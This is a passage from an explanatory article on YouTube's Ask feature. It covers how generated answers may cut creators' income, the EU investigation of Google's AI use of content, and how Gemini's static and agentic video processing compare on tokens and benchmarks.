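YouTube also has a stronger financial reason to protect its sources than Google's web search does. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews reduced clicks to other websites but had no measurable effect on clicks on Google's ads. On YouTube, Google keeps 45% of the advertising revenue from a long-form video, so Google and the creator both lose money when a viewer doesn't open one. YouTube's advertising revenue was $11.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and most of the ads run with videos. That reason would weaken if Google began selling ads inside the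 answers.

The preview test could give much better evidence than comparisons with the web. YouTube can compare people who see previews with similar people who don't, and measure how many videos each group opens, how long they watch and how much creators earn. It would need to report results for small channels separately, because totals could stay stable while some creators gain and others lose.

### A hypothetical channel

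The figures in this example are invented. A creator's income from search depends on how often a video appears, how often people open it and what each view earns:

income = searches × share who watch × revenue per view

Here, "searches" means the searches in which the video appears. Suppose a repair video appears in 100,000 searches a month, 5% of those searches lead someone to open it, and each view earns the creator half a cent:

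100,000 × 0.05 × $0.005 = $25

YouTube then adds generated answers, and the share who open the video falls by 40%, roughly the reduction in web clicks that Agarwal and Sen measured. It might be much larger or smaller for video. The share is now 3%:

100,000 × 0.03 × $0.005 = $15

To earn $25 again, the video would have to appear in about 166,700 searches, or 67% more than before. The increase has to be larger than the fall because each new appearance is also worth less. The general formula is:

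extra searches needed = fall ÷ (1 − fall)

| Fall in the share who watch | Extra searches needed to earn the same |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 58% | 138% |
| 75% | 300% |

Revenue per view could also change. Videos of eight minutes or longer can have ad breaks in the middle, but someone who starts at the relevant moment and leaves after ninety seconds may not reach one. If revenue per view fell by 20% on top of the 40% fall in watching, the creator would need 108% more searches to earn the same amount. If YouTube is right about highly engaged viewers and revenue per view rose by 25% instead, the creator would need 33% more.

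The public view count could meanwhile go up. Suppose people also pause over the clip 20,000 times, long enough for the first frame to play but too briefly to see an ad. Those 20,000 views, plus 3,000 from people who opened the video, would raise its count by 23,000 in a month instead of 5,000, while its income fell from $25 to $15.

A single creator could make up the loss by appearing in many more answers. Creators as a group could do so only if people asked YouTube more questions, because each page has room for only a few videos. Moxley argues that an efficient search stops people from going elsewhere. If so, people would ask YouTube some questions they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT, and more videos could appear in answers. On the web, however, Agarwal and Sen found that people with AI Overviews searched no more often than people without them.

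### Consent and the European investigation

YouTube's published guidance for Ask YouTube describes no setting that would keep a video out of generated answers while leaving it in ordinary search results. A creator could make the video private, but then the public couldn't watch it.

The European Commission is examining a broader version of this problem. On 9 December 2025, PPC Land reported, it opened a formal investigation into whether Google broke EU competition rules by using publishers' content and YouTube videos for AI without paying appropriately or offering a workable way to refuse.

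The investigation was still open at the end of October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, reported on 31 October that the groups had added evidence from the feature's launch in France on 22 July. If the Commission finds against Google, it can fine the company up to 10% of its global annual revenue.

Google has introduced a way for publishers to opt out of its AI search features. The Commission asked news and media publishers whether they planned to use it and which commercial factors would influence their decision, according to *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (The News International, 2026). Publishers had until 28 August to reply. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) suggested that their answers might help decide whether the opt-out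 was enough.

In a separate case this year, the EU fined Google €460 million over its search services under the Digital Markets Act. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the decision did not cover AI Overviews. The decision therefore does not settle any questions about the use of creators' work in AI answers.

Even a good opt-out might not bring back many viewers. Agarwal and Sen noted in an article about their experiment that a publisher who opts out still appears below an AI Overview, and the overview is what reduces clicks. Similarly, if a repair channel withdrew from YouTube's search previews, its video would still sit below the generated answer, which would now feature clips from its competitors.

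## September to November 2026: answering from pictures, sound and live streams

On 1 September 2026, Google released agentic video understanding, a method that lets its Gemini models choose which parts of a video to inspect. Doshi and Lučić (2026) announced it for software developers in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* and said it would come to Ask on the watch page "in the coming months". They did not mention Ask YouTube search.

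### How Gemini reads a video by default

Gemini normally takes one frame, or still picture, from every second of a video, along with the sound. Google's *Video understanding*, a guide for developers, calls this static processing. The model receives all the frames in one pass, whatever the question is. In late October, static processing was still the default for every Gemini model, including Gemini 4.

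A one-hour video yields 3,600 frames. Gemini processes them as tokens, the small units of data that a model works with. In text, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*. Google's *Media resolution* gives 70 tokens for each video frame at the default setting and 25 for each second of sound:

3,600 × (70 + 25) = 342,000 tokens

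The same number of tokens would hold more than 200,000 words of text. At high resolution, which Google recommends for reading dense text or small details, each frame takes 280 tokens and the total rises to about 1.1 million. A spreadsheet tutorial might need that setting, but a cooking video usually wouldn't.

Google's documents differ slightly on these numbers. The video guide gives 66 or 258 tokens per frame and 32 tokens per second of sound, and rounds the total to about 100 tokens per second of video at low resolution and 300 at high. An outside measurement, GDELT Project's *Gemini 3 Flash*, reported that a 30-minute news broadcast used 191,478 tokens at low resolution and 559,560 at high, or about 106 and 311 per second, close to Google's rounded figures.

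Low resolution seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on general questions. *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5* (Baddepudi, Yang and Lučić, 2025) reported 84.7% with the low setting and 85.2% without it on VideoMME, a set of questions about videos. Video length is a bigger constraint, because a model that can handle a million tokens at once has room for about three hours of video at low resolution, or one hour at high.

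### What one frame a second misses

Suppose a dance teacher claps 14 times in five seconds. At one frame a second, Gemini gets five pictures of the teacher's hands, which can't show 14 claps. To count a regular movement from pictures, software needs more than two frames for each repetition, so here it would need at least about six a second. If the teacher clapped exactly twice a second, frames taken once a second could all show the hands in the same position, and they would seem not to move.

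Gemini also receives the sound and might use it to count the claps. Loud music would make this harder, and Gemini would have only the pictures for counting silent movements such as knitting stitches.

Developers can raise the frame rate, but in static mode they must either raise it for the whole video or know in advance which part to extract. At ten frames a second, the dance lesson's images alone would take 2.52 million tokens, too many for a model with a million-token limit. The five seconds of clapping would need only 50 frames, or 3,500 tokens.

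Slower events are less of a problem. In 2025, Baddepudi and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro counting 17 times that the main character in a Google video used a phone. People usually hold a phone for several seconds, so frames taken a second apart can catch each use.

### Looking, then looking again

With the agentic method, the model decides what to load next after seeing what it has already loaded. It can choose frames, audio or transcript for each part of the video, and change the frame rate and resolution as it goes. For the dance lesson, the process might run like this:

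1. Gemini reads the question, "How many times does the teacher clap before the last routine?"
2. It loads the transcript and finds the teacher introducing the last routine just after minute 40.
3. It loads frames from the minute before that at a low frame rate and finds the clapping.
4. It loads those five seconds again at ten frames a second, perhaps with the sound.
5. It counts the claps and answers, or loads more if the pictures are unclear.

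In a similar sample from Google's guide, a user asks for the three main arguments in a lecture. The model inspects the transcript, loads frames to check the slides and then writes its answer. The software returns a record of these steps to the developer. A simplified record listing the parts of the video used to answer a question could also help YouTube viewers.

Starting with the transcript greatly reduces the data to process. At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech is 9,000 words, or roughly 11,000 to 15,000 tokens, compared with 342,000 tokens for the whole video.

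It can also lead the model to inspect the wrong part of the video. If nobody mentions the last routine, the transcript is little help in finding it. Static processing at least covers the whole lesson, though coarsely. Questions about whether something happens at all are especially hard, because the model would have to inspect the entire hour before it could safely answer no.

Some developers had already built loops like this themselves. Google's version does the work within a single request.

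### What Google measured

Google advertised up to 88% fewer tokens, up to 66% lower costs and up to 7% better accuracy. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens by up to 88%* (2026) gives the token and accuracy results behind those claims. Google ran Gemini 3.7 Flash on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), first with static processing and then with the agentic method. One benchmark, Minerva, tests complex reasoning, and the other two test understanding of long videos.

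| Benchmark | Tokens per question, static | Tokens per question, agentic | Accuracy, static | Accuracy, agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | 80,900 | 33,600 | 73.7% | 79.0% |
| LVBench | 300,300 | 36,000 | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| 1H-VideoQA | 397,600 | 47,700 | 87.5% | 88.5% |

The advertised 88% saving and 7% gain in accuracy come from different benchmarks. The 88% saving comes from the two long-video benchmarks; on Minerva, the saving was 58%. The 7% gain comes from Minerva, where accuracy rose from 73.7% to 79.0%, a relative increase of 7.2% but a difference of 5.3 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points on LVBench and by only one point on 1H-VideoQA, and that one-point rise could easily be chance.

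Video length probably explains much of the difference in savings, because a longer video gives the model more to skip. At about 100 tokens per second, the static totals suggest average video lengths of around 13 minutes for Minerva, 50 for LVBench and 66 for 1H-VideoQA.

The improvement looks larger when measured by errors. Gemini answered 26.3% of the Minerva questions wrongly with static processing and 21.0% with the agentic method, a fall of about a fifth. Minerva is meant to be difficult, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary questions on YouTube. The test format may also matter, because in 2025 Baddepudi and colleagues scored their question-and-answer tests as multiple choice, where a guess can be right, whereas viewers ask open questions.

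The savings depend on the baseline, which was one frame per second at low resolution. Google's guide suggests a lower frame rate for long videos with little movement, such as lectures. At one frame every five seconds, static processing of an hour-long lecture would take about 140,000 tokens instead of 342,000, so the agentic method would save much less.

Another of Google's examples starts from a higher baseline. In its guide to tokens, an hour-long lecture is cut from about 1.08 million tokens to about 108,000, a 90% reduction. The first figure matches the high-resolution rate. At the default rate, the lecture would start at about 360,000 tokens, and the reduction would be 70%.

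PPC Land found no chart showing the 66% cost saving and no explanation of how Google calculated it. It estimated from one chart that a 1H-VideoQA question costs about $0.25 with static processing and about $0.10 with the agentic method, a saving of about 60%.

Costs may have fallen less than token use because the loop makes the model reason more, as PPC Land suggested. Developers pay for the tokens a model generates as well as those it reads, and for Gemini 3.6 Flash, a token it generates costs five times as much as one it reads. The explanation fits Google's guide, in which the reasoning used to navigate a video counts as extra tokens.

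The announcement's one outside testimonial came from an engineer at Ponder, which searches raw footage for usable moments. The engineer said the method found as many of these moments as Ponder's own system while using roughly 3.5 times fewer input tokens. That is a saving of about 71%, which PPC Land placed between Google's 58% and 88%. The comparison is misleading because Ponder's system was already agentic, and a 71% saving is more impressive against such a system than against static processing. The saving is still one company's result on one kind of task.

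### Why short clips may start more slowly

With static processing, the model can begin its answer once it has read the video. An agentic model may have to decide where to look, request a segment and wait for it several times before it starts answering. On a two-hour recording, reading less of the video may make up for this delay. A four-minute clip takes only about 23,000 tokens to read in full, so skipping parts of it saves little.

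Google became more cautious about the agentic method within weeks. In early September, its *Video understanding* guide recommended starting with that method as a general rule, and warned that answers about clips under five minutes might start "slightly" later. By late October, Google had removed the general recommendation and the word "slightly", and added that the agentic method could use more tokens in total on short clips and broad questions. Google now recommends static processing for those, and for questions that need a fast reply.

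The announcement included no timings, so the size of the delay is unknown. The delay matters on the watch page because the video keeps playing while the viewer waits. Google recommends static processing for broad questions, and a request to summarize the whole video is one. YouTube could use both methods and choose between them according to the video's length and the question.

### Only the watch page, and not yet confirmed there

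Southern pointed out that Google did not say in its announcement whether the search version would get the new processing. It would take more computing power there, because one answer can draw on several videos.

It is also unclear whether the method has reached the watch page. Google's late October guide describes it only as an option that developers can switch on, and Oberoi didn't mention it when writing about the watch-page tool on 30 November.

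It is also hard to predict how much the tool would improve, because YouTube doesn't explain on its help page how the tool analyzes videos now. If the tool relies mainly on transcripts, its answers about things that presenters show without describing could get much better. Google's benchmarks would then understate the change, since they compare the new method with a model that already processed one frame per second. If the tool already uses static processing, viewers might notice little difference except on long videos and fast movements.

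### Shorts

YouTube first offered the watch-page tool on long-form videos. In October 2026, Petrarca reported that YouTube planned to test Ask YouTube inside the Shorts player. Since the viewer would already be watching something, this would presumably extend the watch-page tool rather than the search. In the August version of the tool's help page, YouTube said only that the tool appeared on "select videos" and didn't mention Shorts.

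Shorts are poorly suited to the agentic method. Many have little speech and convey information through captions, gestures and quick cuts set to music. A transcript would miss most of that, and sampling one frame a second could miss some of the cuts. A three-minute Short, the longest allowed, would take about 17,000 tokens to read in full.

The simplest remedy would be to sample the whole Short at a higher frame rate. A one-minute Short at five frames per second would take 22,500 tokens, fewer than a four-minute video at the default rate. YouTube has not said how the tool would process Shorts.

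### Live streams

YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, announced on 30 November that the tool was coming to "select live streams", but did not say which ones. A viewer who joins late can tap the Gemini icon next to the Share button, then choose a suggested question or type one. According to Oberoi, YouTube promotes this as a way to catch up without pausing the stream or asking other viewers in the live chat. Streamers can pin a chat message that points latecomers to the tool.

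According to YouTube, each answer depends on the viewer's current position in the stream, even if the broadcast has moved further on. Oberoi took this to mean that the tool can't describe what hasn't happened yet, but the rule also appears to exclude past events that the viewer hasn't reached. If someone joins a football match at half-time and rewinds to the kickoff, a tool that follows this rule won't reveal a goal from the thirtieth minute. This avoids a spoiler, but a viewer who wants the current score would have to return to the live broadcast first.

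The rule could also produce outdated answers. If a presenter states a figure in the first hour and corrects it in the second, a viewer who has seen the original statement but not the correction would get the wrong figure.

Live streams are difficult for software to process because they have no finished transcript, often have no chapters, and sometimes last all day. At about 100 tokens per second, a six-hour stream would take 2.16 million tokens with static processing, more than twice what a million-token model can handle. If YouTube includes very long streams, the tool must have some way to select or condense material from them. YouTube has not said how it would do this, but the tool could write notes as the stream goes on, process only the speech, or use the agentic method.

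Some questions about live streams also depend on the picture. A viewer who joins a charity stream late might ask how much money the streamer has raised, but the total may appear only in a corner of the screen and change every few minutes. A system that relied on speech might repeat a figure the streamer mentioned an hour ago instead of the current total shown in the latest frame.

### More than 140 million people in June

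On Alphabet's second-quarter earnings call in July 2026, Sundar Pichai gave a figure of more than 140 million people for June, which covers only the watch-page tool. Southern reported that he also said Google was bringing "that Ask experience to the wider search experience on YouTube", a remark that may have made the two tools easier to confuse.

The June figure is about seven times YouTube's count of more than 20 million for December 2025. Much of that growth probably came from releasing the tool on televisions and in more languages and countries. The two counts may not be fully comparable, because YouTube said people "used" the button in December, while reports of Pichai's remarks describe people who "engaged" with the tool in June. Someone who tapped a suggested prompt once could count the same as someone who asked questions every day.

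If each of those 140 million people asked one question about a different ten-minute video, static processing would take 57,000 tokens per question. At the price developers pay for Gemini 3.6 Flash, $1.50 per million input tokens, the input tokens alone would cost about $12 million. Google's own costs are presumably lower, and it can process a popular video once and reuse the result for later questions. It would gain most from using the agentic method on long videos that few people ask about.
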